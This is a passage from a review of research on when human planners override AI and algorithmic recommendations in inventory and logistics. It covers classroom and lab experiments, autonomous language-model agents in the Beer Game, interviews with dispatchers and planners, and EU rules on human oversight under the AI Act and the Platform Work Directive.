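These patterns show when people stepped in, but not whether each change helped. Reacting to a jump in demand can easily be a mistake. In a test where average demand stayed at about 100, the language model classified one period of 145 as a lasting increase and forecast 145 to 150. Demand in the next three periods was 115, 89 and 102. A person could make the same error, and the average scores include any such mistakes.

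The classical algorithm was also easy to improve on. It gives a sale from last winter the same weight as one from last week, so it can't account for seasons. The European grocer's forecasting software already used the weather and holidays, and planners there added very little. A company that cancels lost orders in its purchasing system wouldn't need a planner to correct for them. The 24% gain therefore probably overstates what people would add to good commercial software.

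### How many people gained

A higher average doesn't prove that any player did better with the AI than both the model alone and the same player with only the classical recommendation. Weak players could have followed the model while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues checked this with their method for finding the minimum share of people who gain from advice in this sense.

| Product | Minimum share who gained | Average difference from the better of the two |
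|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 60.5% | +0.048 |
| Blazer | 30.2% | −0.012 |
| Trousers | 35.9% | +0.022 |

Only the average for swimwear is clearly above zero. For blazers, at least 30% seem to have gained, but the average is slightly negative, so others must have done worse than they or the model would have done alone.

The minimum shares are less certain than they look. Some participants ran out of time, which left about 21 people for each combination of product and form of control. The method uses the largest gap between two such groups, and with groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 or 20 percentage points. The swimwear figure is large enough to remain credible despite this, but the other two are much weaker evidence.

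In the classroom game, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by about 10% on average. This is unusual, because a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that such combinations frequently fail to do so. Baek and colleagues, who cite the meta-analysis, attribute the difference to the nature of inventory control, where decisions follow one another, feedback comes late and clues such as the season matter.

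Another possible reason is that the people and the model were about equally good. People with the classical recommendation scored 0.466 and the model scored 0.482, and they made different errors. If the model had scored 0.70, participants would have had fewer errors to catch and more chances to make a good order worse.

This matters because models keep improving. The computer-only tests used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are lighter, faster versions of their makers' models. Stronger models have appeared since. Baek and colleagues don't explicitly say which model advised the participants. A newer model might detect every lost order, which would remove the participants' most obvious contribution.

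### Changing inputs or orders when the reviewer is a language model

The same paper compares input adjustments with output overrides more cleanly than the two car-parts trials do, although with a language model as the reviewer. Baek and colleagues built 1,320 inventory problems from artificial demand and H&M sales. In one version, the model estimated demand and delivery times, and a classical algorithm computed the order. In another, the model saw the algorithm's order and could replace it. The table gives the scores with Gemini 3 Flash.

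| Problems | Classical algorithm alone | Model changes the inputs | Model can override the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial demand, reliable delivery | 0.677 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| H&M sales, reliable delivery | 0.486 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| Uncertain delivery, some orders lost | 0.154 | 0.218 | 0.385 |
| **All problems** | **0.445** | **0.501** | **0.538** |

When orders arrived on time, changing the classical algorithm's inputs worked slightly better than overriding its orders, because the model detected changes in demand well but the algorithm was better at calculating how much to order. When some orders might never arrive, overriding the orders worked far better, because the algorithm assumed that every order would arrive and no demand forecast could correct for that.

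This supports changing the input when the algorithm can use the information, such as news of a festival, and changing the order when the calculation no longer fits the situation. People may not follow the same pattern, since they are worse than a computer at arithmetic and may know more about the shop.

The tests also show that a reviewer with no extra information can lower performance. When artificial demand varied randomly around a fixed average and deliveries were reliable, the classical algorithm scored 0.802 alone, 0.780 when the model supplied the inputs, and 0.771 when the model could override the order. The model had no private information about this demand, so its changes were responses to random variation.

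### AI agents that ran a supply chain alone

Language models have also managed stock without any person to correct them. The Beer Game is a teaching exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order or make. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players tend to forget beer already on its way, so they order too much and cause a bullwhip effect.

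In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Harvard Business Review, December 2025), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put a language model in each of the four roles. In the best set-up, total costs were 67% lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates. Their technical paper on the same project, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), reports a reduction of up to 80% with another model, Qwen-3 4B.

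Those figures come from runs in which the models had help that players in the standard game don't get. Each model had a budget that capped its orders, and a central program showed all four what customers were buying. The results without this help are a fairer comparison with the students. Qwen-3 4B still cut costs by 77% and GPT-5 mini by 33%, while the older GPT-4o mini roughly doubled them.

The models were also inconsistent. Across 30 runs of the same game, GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927 and a worst cost of 8,644. Its average was a third below the students', but its worst run cost considerably more than an average student team. Long and colleagues asked Qwen-3 4B for each decision 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but this didn't make its orders more stable. They conclude that the instability came from poor ordering rules and not just from random variation in the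 answers.

No person in these experiments received advice from a model or could override one, so the experiments don't directly measure the value of overrides. Someone watching GPT-5 mini could have stopped its most extreme orders, but the budget cap also limits such orders without supervision, and the cap alone cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. This suggests that where a company has such a cap, a planner needs to catch errors of ordinary size, which usually requires information the model lacks.

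### Supervisors who choose between two forecasts

In some companies, a second person reviews the planner's override. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports two experiments on this arrangement. An AI system produced a demand forecast, a planner accepted or revised it, and a supervisor chose which version to use.

In the first experiment, the researchers told supervisors how often planners' changes had improved forecasts overall. The supervisors were too optimistic and showed "mean anchoring", a pull towards an average. Such optimism can lead to worse forecasts. As an invented example, suppose 40% of changes improve the forecast and the supervisor can't tell which ones. A supervisor who rejects every change gets the better forecast 60% of the time, while one who optimistically accepts a random half gets it only 50% of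 the time.

The second experiment broke the figure down by the direction and size of the change, the same features that separated good changes from bad ones in company records. For example, suppose 70% of decreases help but only 30% of increases do, and the two are equally common. The overall figure is then 50%, which doesn't help a supervisor decide which changes to accept. With the detailed figures, the supervisor can accept decreases and reject increases, and be right 70% of the time.

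Supervisors didn't always use such guidance. A bigger contrast between the probabilities made no significant difference by itself. More detail increased the use of the guidance only when the contrast was large. A company that wants supervisors to use its records should therefore show them the categories where planners do very well or very badly, and can probably leave out those near 50%.

### A game in which changes lowered the score

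In a Dutch experiment, changes to the software's plan were associated with lower scores, the opposite of the result in the classroom game. *Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'* (van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024) describes how 150 participants each played three games of ten rounds. Before they knew a round's demand, participants could spend six tokens on parts or finished products, assemble smartphones and game computers, and ship phones from the Netherlands to Germany. Some participants could preview a plan from a trained neural network and apply it with one click.

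Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan, in *Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*, report that participants applied the AI's recommended plan unchanged in 49.7% of rounds. Of the 116 participants who had access to the plan, 13 (about 11%) never changed it. Participants made fewer changes as they gained experience, and those with a better opinion of AI in general changed the plan less.

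Larger changes were associated with lower scores, but the difference was small. Each unit of difference from the plan was associated with a score 0.005 points lower for that round, and participants changed about 1.5 units a round. Even if the harm built up over all ten rounds, it would come to about 0.4 points in a game where participants typically scored about 26. The researchers didn't assign the changes at random, so part of the difference may reflect weaker players changing more.

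The average scores also show that the tool helped only for a while.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who never had the tool (34) | 22.6 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Participants who had it in games 2 and 3 (39) | 23.1 | 26.2 | 25.6 |

Only the gap in game 2 is statistically significant. By game 3, the participants without the tool had caught up, so van Jaarsveld and colleagues suggest that experience and the tool can substitute for each other.

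Private information probably explains why overrides helped in the H&M game but not in the Dutch one. The Dutch game drew demand at random, so participants couldn't predict it from a product description or season. The researchers had trained the network on that same game, so a participant could improve on its plan only by finding a better strategy. The H&M products had seasons and lost orders, which people could recognise but the classical algorithm couldn't. The variance condition predicts this difference.

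### Accepting bad advice

Planners can also do harm by accepting a bad recommendation. None of the experiments above deliberately gave people bad plans, which would be the most direct test of over-acceptance. The trousers case comes closest, because the classical algorithm was badly wrong about stock on its way and participants corrected for it. But they had good reason to be alert, since they managed one product at a time and saw the error repeat.

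Company records show that people also accept recommendations too readily at work. The manufacturers' planners left a few obviously wrong forecasts unchanged. The car-parts managers accepted some recommendations they might have improved, but they made unnecessary overrides far more often.

Rare errors are the hardest to study. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, a planner who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time, and an accuracy report will hardly show the problem. A company could test its planners by inserting a few wrong orders among the recommendations and counting how many they catch, while the software blocks those orders from reaching suppliers. This would measure how well planners notice obvious errors better than how well they use information the software lacks.

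A second AI system is only a partial safeguard. The language model that reviewed the classical algorithm's orders for trousers sometimes accepted the same bad recommendations that people corrected. In the computer-only tests, GPT-5 Mini seemed to do the opposite and ignore the classical algorithm's recommendation, so providing it barely improved the score.

### Losing skill

If the software makes most decisions, planners get less practice and may become worse at the decisions they still make. The Dutch experiment offers a limited test of this, because 39 participants had the tool in game 2 and played game 3 without it. Compared with participants who never had the tool, they should have improved less if relying on it had reduced their practice, and more if they had learned from its plans.

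From game 1 to game 3, their scores rose by 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.9 for those who never had the tool. The difference is well within chance. Individual results varied so much that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2.2 points to a gain of about 1.4. A loss of 2.2 would cancel most of what people normally learn in the game, so the experiment can't rule out a serious effect in either direction.

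The researchers also checked whether participants had learned from the plans to buy more finished products near the end of the game, when there is less time to assemble parts, and to order electronic components early, because they take longer to arrive. Participants who had seen the plans were no better at either. This is a reason to doubt that planners learn good strategy just by approving good plans. They may need someone to explain why the plan calls for buying components so early.

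Going ten rounds without practice is very different from going five years without it. An experienced planner who stops placing orders may remember how for a long time, but a new planner who has only approved orders may never learn. To measure this, a company would have to switch the software off occasionally or ask planners for their own figure before showing them the recommendation.

### Explanations and workload

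In the classroom game, people did better when they saw the language model's recommendation and its reasons than when they saw only the classical recommendation. Baek and colleagues didn't test the language model's recommendation without the reasons, so the whole gain could have come from better advice. A clear explanation can also mislead. When the model treated a demand of 145 in one period as a lasting rise, its explanation plausibly described a trend over three periods. A planner who saw the number without the explanation might have been more suspicious.

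Explanations probably help most when they show the planner which facts the software has used. A note that the algorithm is counting 936 incoming units lets a planner check whether those units exist. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues propose testing three other kinds of help: showing the tool's past results, describing how it works and training people in the task. These could have different effects, because planners can learn from past results how much to trust the tool on average, but they need to know how it works to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

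Reading explanations also makes review take longer. Participants in the classroom game managed only one product, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would hold under a normal workload. Giving guidance every four periods cuts the number of interventions by three-quarters, but the score in the game was 0.07 lower. Reviewing only the most important products, as the forecast trial suggested, may be a better way to save time.

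Workload may affect how much planners trust recommendations, as well as how much time they have. Baek and colleagues cite an experiment by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, *Algorithm reliance: Fast and slow*, as an example of changing the load on the system to improve how people and algorithms work together. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues suggest adding time pressure to the Dutch game. A planner in a hurry might accept more good recommendations and do better, but would also have less time to notice a lost shipment.

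### What students and short games leave out

For some questions, using students instead of managers may matter little. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers got comparable results in the Beer Game, so experience doesn't seem to prevent over-ordering in that game. But participants have only the information researchers show them and general knowledge, such as how summer affects swimwear sales. They can't phone a supplier or remember what happened at last year's festival, so experiments leave out much of the private information that could justify a real override.

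Games also provide information that companies lack. Baek and colleagues told participants the profit on each sale and the cost of holding each item, and showed them the full demand, including sales missed when stock ran out. Real shops don't see those missed sales, and the study of the electronics manufacturer had no figure for the cost of a shortage. A planner who orders extra stock to keep an important customer may be protecting a contract worth far more than the stock, but a game that scores only sales and storage would count that order as a mistake.

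The participants' rewards also differed from those of working planners. The Dutch participants were paid according to their scores, earning about €21 on average, and the classroom game did not affect anyone's grade. A planner may face an angry shop manager over an empty shelf but hear nothing about a slightly overfull warehouse, which gives the planner a personal reason to order too much.

The Dutch sessions lasted about an hour and a half. People can become more willing to use a tool in that time, but sessions this short can't show whether they still check its plans after a year without a serious error.

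## What planners say about why they override

Researchers can interview planners to find out how they treat a planning system after years of use, or what they do when a decision affects a colleague. Planners explain why they override the system, describe their workload and sometimes mention effects that no company measures. Their answers can't establish whether the overrides improved results, because a dispatcher who rejects a route never sees how it would have gone. People also tend to give respectable reasons when asked why they ignored an instruction.

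### Several years with one planning system

Kahr, Rooks, Snijders and Willemsen interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The interviewees included truck drivers. The logistics company DB Schenker supported the study and gave the researchers access. The system apparently planned domestic delivery routes. According to OwnYourAI's unofficial summary of the paper, which may contain mistakes, people sorted the orders beforehand and adjusted the software's routes afterwards.

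*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports that the experts came to trust the system over time, although they could clearly point out its faults. In experiments on algorithm aversion, by contrast, people often gave up on an algorithm once they learned that it made mistakes. The difference may be due to years of use, or to the choice of interviewees, since people who never came to trust the system could have changed jobs before the interviews.

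Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines the interviews with laboratory experiments, including one in which participants planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. As participants became familiar with an AI system, they grew more tolerant of its errors, which Kahr says may not always be appropriate. People's beliefs about the AI and their reliance on it also developed differently over time. A company therefore can't assume that the planners who report the most trust in the software change the fewest routes.

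In DB Schenker's case, Kahr and colleagues found that inconsistencies and frequent efforts to improve the system disrupted the growth of trust and made it harder for the experts to understand and control the software. An invented example shows how an improvement can have this effect. A dispatcher learns that the software always allows 15 minutes too little for unloading at a certain hospital, and adds 15 minutes every time. An update then corrects the error, but the dispatcher keeps adding 15 minutes, so the plan now allows too much time.

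A short note about each update would help with known errors like this one. It is harder to explain what has changed when a company retrains a whole model.

### Overriding a correct route to protect a colleague

The experts also overrode correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. "Correct" presumably means correct by the system's own goals, such as a short driving time.

Suppose the software gives Ann the heaviest round in the depot for the fourth day running, because she starts nearest to it. The dispatcher knows her back hurts and swaps her round with Beth's. The swap adds 40 minutes of driving, which costs about $27 at $40 an hour for a driver and van. In the company's records, the dispatcher has rejected a plan that was $27 cheaper and would have delivered the same parcels. The records contain nothing about Ann's back, or about whether she would have called in sick on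 Friday without the swap.

The festival planner also had information that the software lacked, but in that case sales figures later confirmed that the larger order was right. Data on driving time could not confirm that the dispatcher was right, because the swap served a goal that was not built into the software. If a company ranked its dispatchers by how much driving time their overrides added, the most considerate ones would rank near the bottom.

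To value such overrides, a company would have to record at least:

- the reason for each change, with a category for colleagues' well-being (the reason codes in AWS's forecasting product are all about demand, apart from "Others");
- the cost of both plans at the moment of the change;
- how many heavy stops, late finishes and long days each driver gets;
- sickness absence and resignations over the following months, and how drivers rate their own workload.

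The company could then work out how much the changes must achieve to justify their cost. A $27 swap for Ann every week for 50 weeks costs about $1,333 a year. If replacing a driver costs $8,000, the swaps pay for themselves only if they cut Ann's chance of leaving that year by about 17 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from one easier day a week, although a smaller reduction would be enough if she also took fewer sick days. The company may also think a driver's health is worth $27 a week whether or not she was going to leave.

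Even with these records, the benefit would be hard to measure, because dispatchers give the easier rounds to drivers who are already struggling and are more likely to leave anyway. A simple comparison could make it look as if easier rounds cause drivers to leave. It would be fairer to compare depots that allow such swaps with similar depots that don't.

The company could instead put the goal into the software, for example by limiting each driver to two heavy rounds a week. The optimiser would then look for the plan that meets the limit with the least extra driving, which might be 10 minutes instead of 40. *AI Planner of the Future*, the TU Eindhoven research programme that the interviews belong to, counts people as a dimension of logistics performance, alongside profit and planet. But a rule in the software can cover only what the company is willing to enter as data. A driver may tell a dispatcher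 about a bereavement or an illness but not want it recorded in a planning system.

A rule would also treat all drivers alike, whereas a dispatcher might not. When a dispatcher spares one driver a heavy round, another has to take it, and the interviews can't show whether dispatchers share out these favours fairly.

### Time pressure and favours between planners

Planners had similar motives for ignoring a rule set by managers rather than an algorithm. For *Individual goals and social preferences in operational decisions* (2019), Hofstra, Dullaert and colleagues interviewed 13 transport planners at a large Dutch logistics provider they call MoveEx, and watched six of them work for about two hours each. MoveEx owns no vehicles and buys most of its transport from carriers day by day. Each planning unit handles one country or region. Managers want a planner who receives a request for Spain to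 pass it to the Spanish unit, which knows the carriers there and can combine loads. The planners generally saw this as normal practice but didn't always do it.

| Reason for keeping a shipment | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The client will bring every question back to this planner anyway | Saves the planner time, but the company may miss a chance to combine loads |
| The colleague never passes on shipments in return | The company may miss a chance to combine loads |
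| The shipment is difficult and would burden the colleague | Spares the colleague, but the specialist's knowledge goes unused |
| The planner may find a cheaper carrier | The company may pay less, now and on later shipments |

A log would show all four cases the same way, as a shipment that a planner should have passed on but didn't. The second reason is close to a grudge. One planner said that without goodwill between two people "there won't be any collaboration". The last reason could involve private information and is in the company's interest.

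The planner who kept difficult shipments wanted both to help colleagues and to avoid complaints. The DB Schenker experts may have had mixed motives too, since a dispatcher who protects a driver also avoids an argument with that driver.

Under time pressure, these planners took the option that saved effort, which sometimes meant following the rule and sometimes meant breaking it. Phones rang constantly, and a manager said that planners who took too long over a quotation would lose a €50 margin to a competitor. Several planners passed shipments on because that was quicker, while the planner who had to answer the client's questions found it quicker to keep them. If the same is true of planning software, screen design could matter as much as the quality of the recommendations. A planner in a hurry will tend to accept an order if one click approves it, and may override it if accepting it means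 clearing three warnings.

A worse decision can be worthwhile if it saves the planner time. One planner said that forwarding a shipment might cost €25 more but left time to plan others. If the planner uses that time to bring in one more shipment with a €50 margin, the company is €25 better off overall, although an audit of the first shipment would show only a €25 loss.

Hofstra and colleagues studied thirteen planners at one company, which is too few to show how common any of these reasons is. They present their conclusions as propositions to test and say further research should use transaction data.

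### Checking what generative AI produces

Planners at MoveEx often had no time to weigh all their options. Generative AI, which produces new text, forecasts or scenarios from patterns in its training data, can give a planner hundreds of them. In *Augmentation or overwhelm?*, Shurrab and Jonsson (2026) examined how this affects the planner's job. They compared job adverts from four companies they classed as adopters of generative AI with adverts from eight they classed as non-adopters. They also interviewed four senior people, at Amazon, Tesla, Colgate-Palmolive and the car-parts manufacturer GKN Automotive.

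The Amazon manager said that a planner might once have analysed three scenarios for a big event, while AI can now generate 300, each weighted by the model's estimate of its likelihood. Analyses that used to take 6 to 8 hours of manual work now take 5 minutes. At Colgate-Palmolive, the planner receives a forecast with a written explanation of, for example, how much a promotion should raise sales.

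Shurrab and Jonsson point out that generative AI does not inherently account for physical limits such as machine speed, so planners have to check its scenarios. Checking 300 scenarios at one minute each would take 5 hours and use up most of the time saved. Planners presumably look at only a few, so the software's ranking largely determines which ones they consider.

This also makes overrides harder to define. A planner who changes a suggested order from 90 bottles to 120 has clearly overridden the system, but one who picks the scenario ranked 40th out of 300 has used one of the software's options while disagreeing with its ranking. A company that counted only typed-in changes would miss these choices and wrongly conclude that its planners had stopped using their judgement.

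Shurrab and Jonsson warn of a "dual burden", in which planners have to check the AI's output on top of their old tasks. They suggest that companies automate those tasks, filter the scenarios before planners see them and define who may override what. The warning is plausible, but it rests on earlier research and reasoning about the new roles, and the study didn't measure planners' hours or stress.

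Another weakness is that all four interviewees were senior and none was interviewed as a working planner. A manager can say that an analysis now takes 5 minutes without knowing how long the planner spends worrying about whether it is right. The job adverts do little to fill this gap. All 12 companies wanted advanced Excel skills, and only one explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning as a key requirement, even though Amazon and Colgate-Palmolive already used generative AI in planning. Shurrab and Jonsson attribute this to adverts lagging behind practice, which also makes the adverts poor evidence of what planners do all day.

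### Pressure from sales staff and suppliers

Other people in the company may have strong views about which scenario a planner should choose. The Colgate-Palmolive director told Shurrab and Jonsson that planning skills were about 60% technical ten years ago and are now at least 70% collaboration and business understanding. When interviewing candidates, the director now cares more about how they resolved a disagreement over a forecast than about how they built the forecast.

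Some overrides seem to record the outcome of a negotiation. If the system forecasts 1,000 units, sales staff want 1,400 and the planner enters 1,200, the log shows a 20% increase under the planner's name. That record would mislead anyone judging the planner's skill, because the increase reflects how hard the sales team pushed. To identify such cases, the log would need a field for who asked for the change.

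A good forecast may also help planners resist pressure from colleagues. The director said that planning meetings had moved from negotiating over opinions to debating data. A planner who can show that the last five promotions raised sales by 10% can argue more easily against a colleague who wants to forecast 40%. But the director is a senior manager describing a system that the company chose to buy, and sales staff might describe the meetings differently.

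There is less evidence about pressure from suppliers. The car-parts buyers said that talking to suppliers helped them judge new parts, and the trial results support them. But suppliers also want the retailer to stock their parts, so a buyer can get private information about one part and a sales pitch for another in the same phone call, and may sincerely describe both as market knowledge.

### Accountability without control

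The Amazon manager said that planners now make "million-dollar inventory decisions on their own" where they once needed senior approval. Shurrab and Jonsson argue that this authority grows just as the choices become harder to define. At DB Schenker, changes to the system made it harder for experts to understand and control. Together, the two studies suggest that a planner can gain responsibility for a plan while losing some ability to check it, though neither measured how often this happens.

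In Horváth's *Human-on-the-Hook*, two consultants write that planners may have to review hundreds of recommendations a day, and may accept them almost automatically while remaining accountable for the results. They give no data or source, so this is best treated as a hypothesis. The time pressure is at least realistic, since a planner with 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, with no time left for phone calls or meetings.

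Not all planners accept their software's proposals automatically. Company records show that the car-parts buyers and managers rejected about half of them. The European grocer's planners left most forecasts unchanged. They may have approved them without looking, or looked and found nothing wrong.

Time stamps could help tell these apart. A planner who approves 300 orders in 10 minutes spends an average of 2 seconds on each, which is enough time to notice an order for 12,000 bottles but not to remember a festival.

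The way a company assigns blame may matter as much as the time available. For example, a planner might think an override has a 60% chance of improving an order. Probably nobody will notice if it works, but the planner will have to explain the change if it fails. Nobody asks for an explanation when an unchanged recommendation fails, so accepting the recommendation is safer for the planner, even though the override would probably be better for the company. A company could reduce this bias by reviewing some accepted recommendations that turned out badly as well as failed overrides. A planner who feels answerable for a decision may not be the person who is legally liable for it.

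### How far logistics companies have adopted AI

Planners who have used an AI system for years are probably still rare. *AI Is Already Moving the Logistics Industry Forward* (Weidmann, Distler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy BCG and the logistics-services company Alpega ran in January 2026. It covered 84 experts at logistics providers and 98 leaders at companies that ship goods, across Europe, North America, Asia and the Middle East.

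| | Logistics providers | Shippers |
|---|---|---|
| Have embedded AI in core operations at scale | About 10% | 1% |
| Report measurable improvements from AI | 13% | 7% |

About 40% of the providers had deployed AI beyond pilot projects. The most common use was transport planning and execution, which 64% of providers had adopted, presumably counting pilots. The survey covered many kinds of AI, including shipment tracking and customer-service chatbots, so these figures don't measure how many planners review an algorithm's recommendations each day. They also exclude older optimisation software that companies don't call AI, which planners override too.

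The sample has only 84 people, so 13% is about 11 of them. The regional figures come from even smaller groups, and a few different answers could change them noticeably. In Asia-Pacific, 31% of providers reported success in embedding AI across core operations, compared with 14% in North America and 6% in Europe.

BCG sells advice on AI projects, and Alpega sells services to the same industry. Weidmann and colleagues urge providers to move faster, and the finding that most companies lag behind their customers' expectations supports that sales message. The low share reporting measurable improvements is more credible because it doesn't help BCG sell its advice. About 40% of respondents named unclear returns and gaps in their own capabilities as the main barriers. In North America, 38% worried about whether they could trust or explain the AI's output, a difficulty the DB Schenker experts still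 had after several years.

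## Where European law requires a person who can override

A company in the European Union can legally let software place its stock orders and plan most of its delivery routes without human approval. The law mainly requires a person who can override the software when it makes decisions about workers or when its failure could injure someone. Three laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps, such as food couriers.

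### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the system, and others on the "deployer", the company that uses it. If a parcel company buys a shift planner, the software vendor is the provider and the parcel company is the deployer.

Article 14 is about design. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

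- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It comes close only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. A human-on-the-loop design can therefore be lawful for a shift planner, although the person watching presumably needs enough time to reverse a bad shift before it starts.

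The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the company using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The requirement that overseers have authority could rule out some ways of discouraging overrides. Amazon required a senior executive to approve some changes to its purchasing software's decisions. If a company applied that rule to high-risk shift-planning software, an overseer who had to ask an executive before correcting a shift would arguably lack the necessary authority.

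Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision. A heavy workload isn't automatically evidence of a breach, but a regulator could ask whether the company gave its overseers the necessary support.

### Which logistics systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to read the list, though its examples could still change. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system's classification under the draft depends on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. A company therefore can't avoid the oversight duties by adding an "approve" button.

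Stock replenishment isn't on the list. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't mention food or other goods in shops. The company in the festival example is free to allow or forbid a planner to change the order from 90 bottles to 120.

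The company could still create a high-risk system by using AI to judge its planners. For example, AI software that scores buyers on how often their overrides lose money would be high-risk if managers used the scores in appraisals, because evaluating workers' performance is on the list of high-risk uses. Companies have a lighter duty for any AI system they use, including ordinary replenishment software if it counts as AI. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level.

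**Route optimisation** is generally not high-risk if the software works from addresses, vehicles and travel times. In the European Commission's *Employment* examples, a system that tracks parcels and reports deviations from their expected route is not on the high-risk list, because its purpose is to keep deliveries running smoothly and any monitoring of workers is incidental. The list also excludes an app that suggests busy areas to food couriers, who may ignore the suggestions without being penalised or having their choice recorded.

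Small changes to a routing system could affect whether it is high-risk. If the software gives the hardest rounds to whoever drove fastest last month, it allocates tasks by behaviour. Limiting every driver to two heavy rounds a week probably would not make it high-risk. But a setting that spares a driver heavy rounds because of her bad back would use a personal characteristic, so automating an allowance that a kind dispatcher would make could make the system high-risk.

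Task allocation based on workers' behaviour or traits is on the list. The Commission's example is a scheduling system at a retail or logistics company that ranks workers by their punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and record of accepting or declining shifts. It gives the most important shifts to the highest-ranked workers. Those ranked lower may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and less predictable hours. The Act covers such systems because they may affect workers' careers, livelihoods and rights (Recital 57).

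A manager's signature on the final schedule doesn't change this. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says a system may be high-risk if its output heavily influences how a company evaluates workers, even when a manager formally decides. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as one that only compiles attendance records into a report. The exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, according to *High risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

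The 2026 law that amended the Act makes it harder for a vendor to argue that its scheduler is ordinary optimisation software and not AI, because the law's codes for the bodies that assess AI systems include one for systems "based on search and optimisation". A company that uses freelancers may still fall under the Act. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI* notes that the draft interprets employment broadly, and that the Act can apply to an American company if its system allocates tasks to workers in the EU.

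**Safety components in road traffic** are high-risk too. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples include a system that adjusts traffic lights and one that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges and quaysides. A platform that only analyses traffic flow is not high-risk, because it doesn't directly trigger changes that affect safety.

The amended Act defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. An explanatory passage excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency or performance optimisation, which describes software that shortens van routes. Software that keeps lorries away from low bridges has a safety purpose, but it probably falls outside this entry too, because planning one company's routes is different from managing road traffic.

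### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties apply from |
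|---|---|---|
| Stock replenishment | No | None |
| Route planning that doesn't use workers' behaviour or traits | Generally no | None |
| Shift or task planning based on workers' behaviour or traits | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Traffic-light control | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | Yes, under Annex I, if the product needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

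The last row combines two conditions. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must require third-party assessment. For self-driving forklifts and other machinery, the Omnibus moved most AI requirements into machinery law, where the Commission must have equivalent rules in place by 2 August 2028.

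Systems already in use may avoid these duties for much longer. If a vendor first sells a shift planner in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design after 2 December 2027, its customers can keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements, and the vendor can keep selling the same model. Companies may retrain planning models every few weeks, so this exemption could end soon after that date if retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

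### Delivery platforms

The Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 applies to companies that use automated systems to organise work customers request online, such as food delivery. A haulier that plans routes for its own employees would not usually count as a platform. Its oversight duties cover many self-employed couriers as well as employees.

Article 10 requires a platform to have enough people to oversee decisions that its automated systems make or support. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override those decisions. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

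The Directive also protects overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing this work, which should make them less afraid of being blamed for an override that fails. Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent protection.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close a courier's account. Under Article 11, the courier must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and can discuss the facts with a contact person at the platform. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation.

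Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The AI Act binds companies directly, but the Directive generally binds platforms only through national law, so a courier's rights under it depend on whether their country has passed the necessary rules.

### Uber's two reviewers

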